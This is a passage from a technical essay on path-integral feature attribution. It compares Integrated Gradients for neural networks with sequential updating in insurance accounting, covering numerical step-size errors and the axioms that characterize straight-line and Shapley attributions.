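where $x$ is the dollar's price in euros, $r$ the interest rate and $s$ the credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand because the company might default.

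In 2022, with quarterly steps, the largest and smallest credits for the exchange rate across the six possible orders differed by 1.9 percentage points of the bond's face value. Daily steps did not always reduce the range much. In 2003 they left a range of 0.9 points for the interest rate. With monthly steps, the range over the twenty years averaged 0.4 points for the exchange rate, 0.3 for the interest rate and 0.2 for the credit spread.

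The lack of convergence is clearer in the remainder that one-at-a-time changes leave unexplained. Its average size was 0.4 points with annual steps and 0.3 with daily ones. A year has about 250 trading days, so if the remainder shrank like $1/n$, the daily figure would be below 0.002.

Credits averaged over all six orders no longer depend on order, but they still depend on step size. In 2022, the averaged credit for the exchange rate varied by 1.0 point across annual, quarterly, monthly, weekly and daily steps, partly because finer steps use more of the path. But monthly and daily results differed by less than 0.2 points for every factor in every year, so Flaig and Junike recommend averaging with monthly or finer steps for bonds like this one. Annual and daily updating gave similar results in Atchadé and colleagues' life-insurance example, but they regard this as an exception.

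### What a sum of gradients misses

To approximate IG, a computer averages the gradient over $n$ points on the line and multiplies each component by the change in that input. For $x_1^2 x_2$, using ten steps and taking the gradient at the left end of each gives attributions of 0.57 and 0.285. They sum to 0.855, which is 0.145 less than the true change. With twenty steps, the error falls to 0.074. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that the error of a variant of IG also roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled, on artificial data with 100 inputs.

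Taking ten gradients, one at the middle of each step, does much better. It gives credits of 0.665 and 0.3325, which sum to 0.0025 less than 1. Averaged sequential updating with ten steps gives 0.665 and 0.335, which sum to exactly 1 because the two errors cancel. But its credit for $x_2$ is further from the correct ⅓ than the midpoint credit is.

An insurer may still prefer sequential updates on a fine grid, because its accounts have to balance. Junike and colleagues recommend this method partly because approximating the integrals numerically can lose exact additivity.

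### Why passing the completeness check is not enough

Sundararajan and colleagues advise users of IG to add up the attributions, compare the total with the change in the output, and use more steps if the two disagree. This completeness check takes little compute and finds many bad calculations, but it can't find errors that cancel in the total.

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2^2$, again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The function splits into a part for each input, so the correct credits are 2 and −1. Its partial derivatives are $1 + 2x_1$ and $-2x_2$. A single gradient at the start gives credits of 1 and 0, which sum to the true change of 1, so the check passes even though both credits are wrong by 1.

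Finite steps also leave error in real networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to calculate IG exactly for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise-linear operations such as ReLUs. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, and the line from baseline to input crosses a limited number of them. Their algorithm follows the line through the network layer by layer and records where any unit switches on or off. The gradient is constant between neighbouring switches, so multiplying it by the length of that piece gives the piece's exact contribution. For example, the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has two pieces between 0 and 2, with slopes 1 and 0, so two gradients are enough.

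The usual practice is to take enough steps for each image that the attributions sum approximately to the change in output. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on three image classifiers by comparing the results with exact IG values. The mean relative error was still about 25% for one network, 24% for another and 45% for the largest.

A stable ranking of the inputs does not guarantee a small error either. In the left-endpoint calculation above, 0.57 and 0.285 have the correct two-to-one ratio, but both are 14.5% too small. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, found a much larger discrepancy when they attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer to the words of a question. They used a variant of IG that samples random points on the line. With an all-zero baseline, taking more samples barely changed the ranking, with a median rank correlation of 0.984 over four artificial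 test cases. Yet the sum of the attributions differed from the correct total by a median of 0.64, on an uncertainty score that runs from 0 to 1.

A better test is to double the number of steps and check whether each credit changes. In the example with $x_1 + x_1^2 - x_2^2$, going from one left-endpoint gradient to two changes the credits from 1 and 0 to 1.5 and −0.5, although the total remains 1. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), which applies IG to networks that predict properties of porous crystals, uses a similar test. It counts a score as stable only if raising the number of steps, for example from 256 to 512, changes the score by no more than 5% plus a tiny absolute allowance.

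### How many steps are enough?

The error depends on how abruptly the gradient changes along the line. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports a case in which four steps recovered 99.4% of the change in a weather network's predicted temperature. It recommends eight steps because the error at four varied between predictions. For the two crystal networks, 256 steps kept the error in the total within 5% in 96% of cases for one and 98% for the other, and 512 steps did so in more than 99% of cases for both.

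Language models usually need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the error levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. Qwen converged more slowly, and the experiments used 1,000 steps.

The error varies widely between individual inputs, which these figures don't show. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, tested 100 news texts on BERT, an earlier language model. The attributions summed to within 5% of the correct total by 100 steps for more than 60 of the texts and by 1,000 steps for 98. But this counts texts from the first time they met the target, and the error could rise again with more steps. Even with 5,000 steps, the sum was off by more than 700% for some texts.

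Their explanation is that the gradient is close to zero along most of the line and very large in a few short stretches. If no grid point falls in such a stretch, the sum leaves out most of the change, but a slightly different grid may have a point there. The saturating function shows the same effect on a small scale. If we count the slope at the kink as 0, left-endpoint sums give exactly 1 for every even number of steps and $1 + 1/n$ for every odd number $n$, so two steps are more accurate than 99. Makino and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps separately for each text until the error settles.

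The placement of the points also matters. On Sotoudeh and Thakur's three networks, the left-endpoint rule needed on average 137 to 269 gradients to stay within 5% of exact IG. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two ends of the line half weight, needed 92 to 223. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000. Exact IG needed between 2,583 and 14,065 gradients, one for each linear piece, so it is more useful for checking an approximation than for everyday work. Swain and Singhi's *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) reduced the computation by up to a factor of four by optimising the choice of points.

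For polynomials, a few well-chosen points leave no error. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which uses unequally spaced points, integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly with $m$ points. Along the line, the partial derivatives of $x_1^2 x_2$ are $2t^2$ and $t^2$, so two gradients, at $t \approx 0.211$ and $t \approx 0.789$, give exactly ⅔ and ⅓. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a network for graph data that uses this property. They replaced ReLU with a quadratic function, so a network with $L$ such blocks is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$ and needs $2^{L-1}$ gradients, or eight for four blocks. The rule loses its advantage when the gradient has sudden spikes. On BERT and RoBERTa, Makino and colleagues consistently got better results from equally spaced points.

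### What each method costs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Sequential updating in one order with 50 steps takes about 7.5 million forward passes, one per update. IG with 50 steps takes 50 gradient evaluations, because one backward pass yields the partial derivatives for all inputs at once. Even if a gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, sequential updating takes about 50,000 times as much computation as IG.

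Insurers have far fewer inputs. With the 47 risk factors of EIOPA's benchmark portfolios, twelve monthly steps in two opposite orders take 1,128 valuations. Sequential updating also needs no derivatives, which financial firms' software may not supply. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) makes this point about American banks, which must explain why this year's forecast of credit losses differs from last year's. Banks typically do so with sequential updating in a single step.

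Mei and Lin show that a bank can compute the exact Shapley value when there are only a few inputs. Different orders pass through many of the same combinations of old and new inputs, so the bank can save each result and reuse it. With $k$ inputs there are $2^k$ combinations, and the bank already has the forecasts for two of them. Ten inputs therefore take only 1,022 further runs. Twenty inputs take over a million, and Mei and Lin suggest attributing the change to groups of related inputs first, then dividing each group's share among its members. The result differs from the ordinary Shapley value because it averages only over orders that keep each group together.

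## Do the same axioms force path integration for neural networks?

A network researcher usually has only a baseline and an input, with no record of how one turned into the other. Christiansen's normalization and stability axioms are conditions on a recorded history, so they don't apply. Sundararajan and colleagues took their axioms from cost sharing, which also involves no history. An economist divides a telephone bill using the number of minutes each department used and what any combination of minutes would cost, not the order of the calls.

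### What economists had proved

The straight-line formula comes from Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. Billera, Heath and Raanan applied the theory to internal telephone rates in 1978, a case cited in *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices*. Two 1982 papers, one by Billera and Heath and one by Mirman and Tauman, each gave a set of axioms that only this formula satisfies. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2025), both relied on a form of proportionality. This means that if a telephone bill depends only on total minutes, each department pays in proportion to its own minutes.

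Friedman, in *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, worked out which rules are possible without proportionality, and later gave a direct proof in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). Let $x_i$ be department $i$'s use and $C(x)$ the total cost. His theorem assumes that

- $C$ is zero when nobody uses anything, so the baseline is zero;
- $C$ never falls when use increases;
- no department pays a negative share, and the shares sum to $C(x)$;
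- the rule satisfies dummy and linearity (which cost-sharing papers, confusingly, call additivity).

Every such rule is then an average of path methods:

$$A_i(C) = \int A_i^{\gamma}(C)\, d\mu(\gamma)$$

Here $A_i^\gamma$ is the credit along the path $\gamma$, and $\mu$ is a set of weights that sum to 1 and are the same for every cost function. All the paths are monotone, so no department's use falls along the way from zero to $x$.

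The reason is easier to see when use comes in whole units. Suppose department 1 uses two units, department 2 uses one, and the cost is $x_1^2x_2$, so the bill is 4. The three possible orders of adding the units give departments 1 and 2 shares of 0 and 4, 3 and 1, or 4 and 0. Every rule that meets the conditions is a weighted average of these three, for the following reasons.

1. By linearity and dummy, a department's share is a weighted sum of the cost increases on the steps where that department adds a unit.
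2. The shares must sum to the bill for every cost function. This is possible only if, at each intermediate combination of units, the weights on the steps leading in equal the weights on the steps leading out. The weights therefore behave like one litre of water flowing through pipes from the start to the end.
3. Since no share is negative, no weight is negative either. All the water flows towards higher use, and any such flow is a mixture of direct routes from start to end.

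Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, also represent rules for whole units as network flows and prove a more general result that does not assume the dummy axiom.

### What went wrong in 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman's theorem for the claim that path methods are the only attributions satisfying dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. They argued that this cost-sharing theorem carries over to networks because cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. In cost sharing it holds automatically, because the rule depends only on the cost function.

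The claim fails even under the conditions of Friedman's theorem, because the theorem gives averages of path methods, and such an average need not be a path method itself. With two inputs, the joint effect is the double integral of the mixed derivative over a rectangle. A monotone path divides this rectangle in two and attributes the joint effect from one side entirely to $x_1$ and from the other entirely to $x_2$. The Shapley value averages the two paths along the edges, so it splits the joint effect from every part of the rectangle equally between the inputs. No single path can do that for all functions. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in a later remark that averaging over paths produces other methods that satisfy their axioms.

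The more serious problem is that attributions must be allowed to be negative, because brightening a pixel can lower a network's score. In cost sharing, a rule has non-negative shares by definition, so this condition is not among the four axioms on the 2017 list, and nothing on the list replaces it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, with Tianjian Huang, published counterexamples in 2022 to the claim that the axioms force path integration.

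A small example uses $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, input $(1,1)$, and a path that reaches the input, goes once around the unit square, and stops there.

| Part of the path | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) to (0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) to (1,0) | 0 | −1 |
| (1,0) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | −1 |

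The attribution to $x_2$ is −1, even though both variables increase from the baseline to the input and the function never decreases when either variable increases. Each extra lap would add 1 to the attribution for $x_1$ and subtract 1 from that for $x_2$. Like every path method, this method satisfies all four axioms on the 2017 list. But no average over monotone paths can match it, because on a monotone path both attributions for $x_1x_2$ lie between 0 and 1. So the four axioms do not imply Friedman's conclusion once negative attributions are allowed.

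*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) still repeats the original claim, crediting Friedman with proving that the path method is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy.

### The repair

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply the missing condition, non-decreasing positivity (NDP). If $f$ never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input, NDP requires every attribution to be at least zero. Unlike the cost-sharing condition, NDP places no direct restriction on functions that sometimes fall.

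Their theorem covers analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. For these functions, an attribution satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The weights in this average may depend on the baseline and the input, but not on $f$. A companion theorem extends the result to ReLU networks under conditions on how the paths meet the kinks.

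The proof turns an arbitrary function into one that Friedman's theorem covers. We can assume that every feature increases from its baseline value to its input value, since we can reverse the axis of any feature that decreases.

1. Choose a constant $c$ so large that no partial derivative of $f$ is below $-c$ anywhere between baseline and input. Then
$$g(x) = f(x) - f(x') + c\sum_i (x_i - x_i')$$
is zero at the baseline and never falls when an input rises.
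2. By NDP, the attributions for $g$ and for every other function of this kind are non-negative. Friedman's conditions hold, so these attributions are an average over monotone paths, with the same weights for all such functions.
3. By dummy and completeness, the added term gives input $i$ exactly $c(x_i - x_i')$, and every path method gives it the same amount. Linearity allows us to subtract it again, which leaves the same average over paths for $f$.

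For example, $f = -x_1x_2$ falls as its inputs rise from 0 to 1, but $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ does not. IG gives each input ½ for the second function and 1 for the added $x_1 + x_2$, so each input gets ½ − 1 = −½ for $f$.

Conversely, if $f$ never falls when an input rises, every partial derivative is at least zero. No input decreases along a monotone path, so each credit is a sum of non-negative terms and is itself non-negative.

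Sarpong and Commey write that each characterization of IG fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance. This is wrong for some results built on the repaired theorem, which start with all attributions of analytic functions and derive the paths from the axioms.

### Can we drop NDP?

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn conjectured that, without NDP, the remaining axioms still lead to averages over paths, though the paths need not be monotone. The 2025 paper keeps NDP in the theorem. *GRALIS* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, restates the theorem in the same form.

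The conjecture is true for whole units. Without NDP, some weights can be negative, meaning that water flows backwards through some pipes. The flow is still an average of routes from start to end, as long as the routes may turn back and go around loops.

With continuous inputs, however, the axioms also allow rules of a very different kind. For two inputs that move from 0 to 1, let

$$A_1 = f(1,0) - f(0,0) + \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)$$

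and let $x_2$ get the rest of the change. This rule is complete and linear. It also satisfies dummy, because the mixed derivative is zero whenever $f$ ignores one of the inputs. Now apply it to the ripple $f = \sin(kx_1)\sin(kx_2)/k$, where $k$ is a multiple of $4\pi$. The slopes of $f$ never exceed 1, so a path method can give $x_1$ at most the length of its path. But this rule gives $x_1$ a credit of $k$, which can be as large as we like. No average over paths can match that for every $k$ if the average length of the paths is finite.

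We can exclude such rules by also requiring that the credit for $x_i$ not exceed some fixed multiple of the steepest slope of $f$ in $x_i$. The credits then describe a flow of finite size from baseline to input, like the water in the pipes. If we send the flow back to the baseline along a straight line, it has no source or sink. Smirnov proved in 1993 that any such circulation is an average over curves, a result restated in *Smirnov-decompositions of vector fields* (2024). These curves can be joined into paths from baseline to input, so the conjecture holds under this extra condition. Without NDP, then, the argument also needs a continuity condition, as it needs stability for insurers.

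### The two theorems side by side

| | Insurers | Network researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | One, held fixed | All analytic functions |
| Data | The whole path, possibly with delays | Baseline and input |
| Credits sum to the change | At every moment | Only at the end |
| Zero credit | For a factor while it is not moving | For an input that never affects $f$ |
| Link between cases | Stability: similar records get similar credits | Linearity: credits for sums of functions |
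| Condition on signs | None | NDP |
| Result on smooth paths | One line integral, along the recorded path | Any average of line integrals over monotone paths |

The two sets of axioms share only completeness, which is weaker for networks. Together with normalization, the insurers' version determines the credits at each small step, whereas a network researcher checks only the final total. Many different sets of credits can have the same total, so the network axioms cannot determine where the credit arose along the way.

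Most of the difference disappears if a network researcher is given a path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a smooth path supplied by a user or a generative model, a set of axioms for that path forces the line integral along it. This is the closest counterpart for networks to Christiansen's result, but it leaves open which path to use.

Without a path, the possible answers vary widely but are still limited, because the same weights must apply to every function. For $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, $x_1$ can get any credit from 0 to 1. But if it gets ½ there, its credit for $x_1^2x_2$ must be between ½ and ¾. The upper end comes from the path that moves $x_1$ halfway, then $x_2$ all the way, then $x_1$ the rest of the way. If we also require symmetry for every symmetric function, the range narrows to between ½, the credit from the Shapley value, and ⅔, the credit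 from IG.

### Is linearity a reasonable demand?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend linearity with the example of a model that averages the outputs of several others. Its attributions should be the same average of the other models' attributions, and doubling a model's output should double its attributions. Linearity also helps explain why a network scored "cat" above "dog", because the attributions for the difference between the two scores are the attributions for "cat" minus those for "dog".

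Even methods from outside this theory often satisfy linearity. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) names two methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, that do not satisfy completeness and linearity together. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random inputs, and LIME fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the network's output. By the paper's definitions, both are linear in the network's function, so they lack completeness.

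But the theorem relies on linearity more than these examples suggest. A rule that divides the change equally among all inputs on which the function depends satisfies completeness, dummy and NDP. For $x_1 + 10x_2$ on the unit square, it gives each input 5.5, which is absurd, and only linearity rules it out.

Linearity also rules out some methods that are not absurd. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* proposes a path that moves in directions where the gradient is large, so the path depends on the network. A simpler rule of this kind shows the conflict. Start at $(0,0)$ and first move whichever input raises the function more on its own, then the other:

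- For $x_1 + x_1x_2$, $x_1$ goes first and the credits are 1 and 1.
- For $2x_2 + x_1x_2$, $x_2$ goes first and the credits are 1 and 2.
- For the sum of the two functions, $x_2$ goes first and the credits are 3 and 2, although the separate credits add up to 2 and 3.

Someone explaining one score of one network may not mind this. Linearity is compelling mainly when people add or subtract scores. Without it, the theorem no longer rules out paths that change with the function. Insurers don't need the axiom for this, because their path comes from the data. Their credits are linear anyway when the recorded path is smooth.

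In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) keep linearity but drop completeness and dummy as too restrictive. They show that any method satisfying all three equals the gradient times the change in each input, plus a remainder, and conclude that such methods give similar attributions. But the remainder can be large. For $x_1^2x_2$, with the gradient taken at $(1,1)$, it is twice as large as the IG attributions. Their bound on the remainder assumes that functions with nearly equal values get nearly equal attributions. IG doesn't have this property, because adding a tiny ripple to a function can change its gradient a lot.

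Without the two axioms, a method can also give credit to an input that the function ignores. One of the alternatives constructed without them sets the attribution for $x_1$ to the function's average over all values of $x_2$, with $x_1$ held at its actual value. For the function $f = x_2$ on the unit square, $x_1$ gets ½.

### Is NDP?

The case for NDP is that an input cannot have contributed to a fall in the output if moving it towards its final value never lowers the output. A real network will rarely meet this condition, because it requires that no partial derivative have the wrong sign anywhere between baseline and input. But combined with linearity, NDP constrains the attributions of every network, as the proof above shows.

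NDP would be a mistake for insurers. Suppose a European holds a stock worth 100 dollars when a dollar costs 1.00 euro. The stock rises to 200 dollars, the dollar falls to 0.80 euros, the stock falls back to 110 dollars, and the dollar then recovers to 1.10 euros. The holding has gone from 100 to 121 euros, and both the stock and the dollar are higher than at the start. The dollar's fall cost the investor 40 euros because the stock was then at 200 dollars, and its recovery earned back only 33 because the stock was at 110. The exchange rate therefore gets −7 euros and the stock 28. This attribution correctly describes what happened to the investor, but NDP forbids it.

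A network's input usually has no such history. If a path darkens a pixel and then brightens it again, the resulting negative credit may come entirely from a detour the researcher invented, and NDP is a sensible way to exclude such credit. The case for NDP is weaker when the intermediate inputs are meaningful themselves. On a path through realistic images, for instance, a pixel might well darken before it brightens. *GRALIS* deliberately admits non-monotone paths, so it accepts attributions that violate NDP. Anyone who uses such a path needs a reason to think its detours reveal something about the network.

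## What singles out the straight line among all paths?

The axioms for networks allow any average over monotone paths, so moving all inputs in proportion, as IG does, requires a further reason. Sundararajan and colleagues offered symmetry as that reason. According to their 2017 theorem, IG is the only path method that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. The theorem has a gap, and the results that close it add axioms that not everyone would accept.

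### What symmetry leaves open

The 2017 argument works if every input goes from 0 to 1. With two inputs, the path runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ in a plane with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. For $f = x_1x_2$, the credit for $x_1$ is $\int x_2\,dx_1$, the area under the path, and the credit for $x_2$ is the area above it in the unit square. The function is symmetric in the two inputs, so the two areas must be equal.

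A path with one bulge below the diagonal and an equal bulge above it would pass this test, but we can test each bulge separately with another function. Suppose the path stays below the diagonal between $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$. Let $g(x)$ be 0 up to $x = a$, rise with slope 1 until $x = b$, and then stay constant. The function $g(x_1)g(x_2)$ is also symmetric, and along a monotone path it changes only between those two points, where the path is below the diagonal, so $x_1$ gets less credit than $x_2$. Only the diagonal passes every test of this kind.

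Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, supplied a function of this type because the one in the original proof has two different values in the same region. They also found that the symmetry axiom does not constrain two inputs that start or end at different values. In a photograph with a black baseline, all pixels start at 0 but most end at different brightnesses, so the axiom only requires pixels of equal brightness to rise together.

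Lerma and Lucas used this freedom to construct a path that runs straight when the two inputs match and bends when they don't. From $(p_1,p_2)$ to $(q_1,q_2)$ it is

$$\gamma_i(t) = p_i + t(q_i - p_i) - t(1-t)\,K s_i, \qquad K = (p_1-p_2)^2 + (q_1-q_2)^2$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if input $i$ rises, −1 if it falls and 0 if it stays put. When the inputs start level and end level, $K$ is zero and the path is straight. Lerma and Lucas meant all these paths to be monotone, but that is only true if $K$ is no larger than the distance each moving input travels. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path that is always monotone:

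$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\,t^{(x_i - x_i')^2}$$

From $(0,0)$ to $(1,\tfrac12)$ this is the curve $x_2 = \tfrac12 x_1^{1/4}$, where $x_2$ rises mostly at the very beginning. The table gives the value of $x_2$ on each path at several values of $x_1$, and the credits for $x_1x_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ on the straight line | $x_2$ on Lerma and Lucas's path | $x_2$ on Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's path |
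| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.354 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.219 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credits for $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.229, 0.271 | 0.4, 0.1 |

Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. But the example shows that symmetry alone does not justify them.

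A stronger symmetry axiom doesn't single out the straight line either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered one that requires the credits to swap whenever we swap the labels of two interchangeable inputs, even if the inputs have different values. Both bent paths satisfy it, because their formulas treat the two labels alike.

The 2017 theorem also assumes that the path is the same for every function. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a method that chooses a path for each function, and points out that such a path preserves symmetry if the inputs that are interchangeable in that function move together. The other inputs can move at any pace.

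### Changing the units

Affine scale invariance (ASI) closes the gap. If a model takes a temperature as an input, ASI requires the same credits whether we supply it in Fahrenheit or in Celsius, provided we convert the model too. In symbols, let $T$ replace one input $x_i$ by $cx_i + d$, with $c \neq 0$. Then

$$A(x, x', f) = A(T(x),\, T(x'),\, f \circ T^{-1})$$

where $f \circ T^{-1}$ is the model that first converts the input back to the old unit.

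This forces a path method to use one path shape for all inputs and baselines. If every input differs from its baseline value, exactly one change of units moves the baseline to $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input to $(1,\dots,1)$. The credits must be the same in the new units, so the path between those two points determines the credits everywhere else, and every other path is a stretched copy of it. Between those two points, all inputs start at 0 and end at 1, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces the path to be the diagonal. Stretching a diagonal gives a straight line, so the other paths are straight too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms.

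The bent path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,\tfrac12)$ divides $x_1x_2$ into credits of 0.4 and 0.1. If we measure $x_2$ in units half as large, it ends at 1 instead of ½, the path to the new endpoint is straight, and the credits change to 0.25 each. ASI rules out this dependence on units, which an explanation shouldn't have. ASI alone would still allow any fixed shape, such as stretched copies of the path $x_1 = t$, $x_2 = t^2$.

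The theorem also fails without the restriction to monotone paths. Consider a path that goes from $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, returns along the diagonal to $(0,0)$, and then goes through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Its credits are the sum of the credits from the two sequential orders, minus the IG credits. The two inputs get equal credit for every symmetric function, and stretched copies of the path satisfy ASI. Yet for $x_1^2x_2$ the path gives ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅔ to $x_2$, the reverse of IG.

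Restricting the theorem to a single path matters even more, because the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, also satisfies symmetry and ASI. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on the grounds that using one path takes less computation. That is a good practical reason to use IG, but it doesn't show that the Shapley value is wrong.

Together, the two axioms also make all inputs interchangeable once each is measured as a fraction of its own change. Suppose a medical model compares a patient aged 60 with a cholesterol level of 6 to a reference patient aged 40 with a level of 4. Both inputs go from 0 to 1 in the new units, so they must move together along the path.

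This ignores any causal relation between them. *Causal Integrated Gradients* evaluates the model's gradient at the same points on the straight line but passes part of an input's credit to the inputs that cause it. For example, if $x_2$ copies $x_1$, then $x_1$ gets all the credit for $x_1x_2$, although the function is symmetric. The method preserves symmetry only under conditions on the causal graph, and it violates the dummy axiom because an input that the model ignores can still receive credit through its effects on other inputs. It suits questions about which gene set off a change in a cell, whereas IG suits questions about which numbers the model used.

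### Proportional shares

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's next result takes linearity, completeness, NDP, ASI and proportionality as axioms, but does not assume that the attribution follows a path. Proportionality is the rule from the telephone bill. It requires the inputs' credits to be proportional to their values if the baseline is zero and $f$ depends only on the sum of the inputs.

Their proof takes a 1999 cost-sharing theorem by Friedman and Moulin and uses the same added linear term as the NDP theorem to extend it to functions that can fall. For polynomials there is a more direct way to see why the axioms lead to IG. By proportionality and ASI, any function of a weighted sum $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2$ with positive weights must have credits in the ratio $c_1 : c_2$ when both inputs go from 0 to 1. Take the cube of this sum. The total change is $(c_1+c_2)^3$, so the credit for $x_1$ is

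$$c_1(c_1+c_2)^2 = c_1^3 + 2c_1^2c_2 + c_1c_2^2$$

The function itself expands to

$$c_1^3x_1^3 + 3c_1^2c_2\,x_1^2x_2 + 3c_1c_2^2\,x_1x_2^2 + c_2^3x_2^3$$

By linearity, the credit for $x_1$ is the same weighted sum of its credits for the four products. The two expressions must agree for all positive weights, so their coefficients must match. Matching the coefficients of $c_1^2c_2$ makes three times the credit for $x_1^2x_2$ equal to 2, so that credit is ⅔, as in IG. The first expression has no $c_2^3$ term, so $x_1$ gets no credit for $x_2^3$, which is why dummy is not on the list of axioms.

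Higher powers determine the credits for all other polynomials in the same way. NDP extends the result to other functions because it prevents a small change in a function's slopes from causing a large change in the credits.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for shared costs than for networks. Unlike minutes, age and cholesterol don't add up to a meaningful total. Combined with ASI, however, the axiom covers weighted sums, and a single artificial neuron computes a function of a weighted sum. The axiom then requires the credits for the neuron's output to be proportional to the terms in its sum, which many people would accept.

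Proportionality is less convincing when a neuron needs several inputs at once. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with a zero baseline and the input $(1, \tfrac12)$ outputs ½, and proportionality gives ⅓ to $x_1$ and ⅙ to $x_2$. But removing either input reduces the output to 0, so both are equally necessary. Someone who cares about that would prefer the Shapley value, which gives ¼ to each.

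### Comparing slopes

Symmetric monotonicity, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapt from a 1985 paper by the economist Peyton Young, compares credit per unit across different inputs and functions. Credit per unit is an input's credit divided by the distance the input has moved. If the slope of $f$ in $x_i$ is nowhere greater than the slope of $g$ in $x_j$ between baseline and input, then $x_i$ must not get more credit per unit for $f$ than $x_j$ gets for $g$. An input that does not move must get zero credit. IG is the only attribution method for analytic functions that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, dummy and linearity.

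On the unit square, the axiom gives the credits for $x_1^2x_2$ in three steps.

1. The slope of $x_1^2x_2$ in $x_2$ is $x_1^2$. This is also the slope of $\tfrac13x_1^3$ in $x_1$.
2. Equal slopes imply equal credits per unit, because the axiom applies in both directions. By dummy and completeness, $x_1$ gets ⅓ for $\tfrac13x_1^3$, so $x_2$ gets ⅓ for $x_1^2x_2$.
3. By completeness, $x_1$ gets the remaining ⅔.

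Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use induction to treat all products of powers this way. For other functions, they approximate the slope from above and below with polynomials, and monotonicity then bounds the credit between two values that converge to IG. For ReLU networks, the proof needs either NDP as an additional axiom or a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares slopes over short intervals, since a slope may not exist at a kink.

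A weaker axiom that compares only the same input in two functions would not single out IG. Every average over monotone paths satisfies it, because a larger slope has a larger integral. The result therefore depends on comparing different inputs, which is hard to justify without already having a straight line in mind. In $\tfrac13x_1^3$, the slope for $x_1$ is $x_1^2$, which has to grow as $x_1$ moves because no other input matters. In $x_1^2x_2$, the slope for $x_2$ is also $x_1^2$, but $x_1$ could have moved earlier or later than $x_2$. Giving $x_2$ the same credit here as $x_1$ gets in the first function amounts to assuming that the two inputs move in step.

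The comparison also requires a unit of one input to be comparable with a unit of another, such as a year of age with a unit of cholesterol. But the result doesn't depend on the units, because IG satisfies the axiom in all of them.

### Should $x_1$ get a hundred times as much as $x_2$?

The fourth characterization starts from the attribution for monomials, which are products of powers of the inputs, with each input measured from its baseline value. The monomial rule divides the change in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets two thirds of the change in $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_2$ gets one third.

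Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the rule with $x_1^{100}x_2$, where both inputs move 2 units from a baseline that we can take to be zero. The output rises from 0 to $2^{101}$. Along the straight line, IG gives $x_1$

$$2\int_0^1 100\,(2t)^{99}(2t)\,dt = \tfrac{100}{101}\,2^{101}$$

and leaves $\tfrac{1}{101}$ of the change for $x_2$. The Shapley value gives half to each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have moved. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and consider the division by exponents equitable, since $x_1$ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors in the product.

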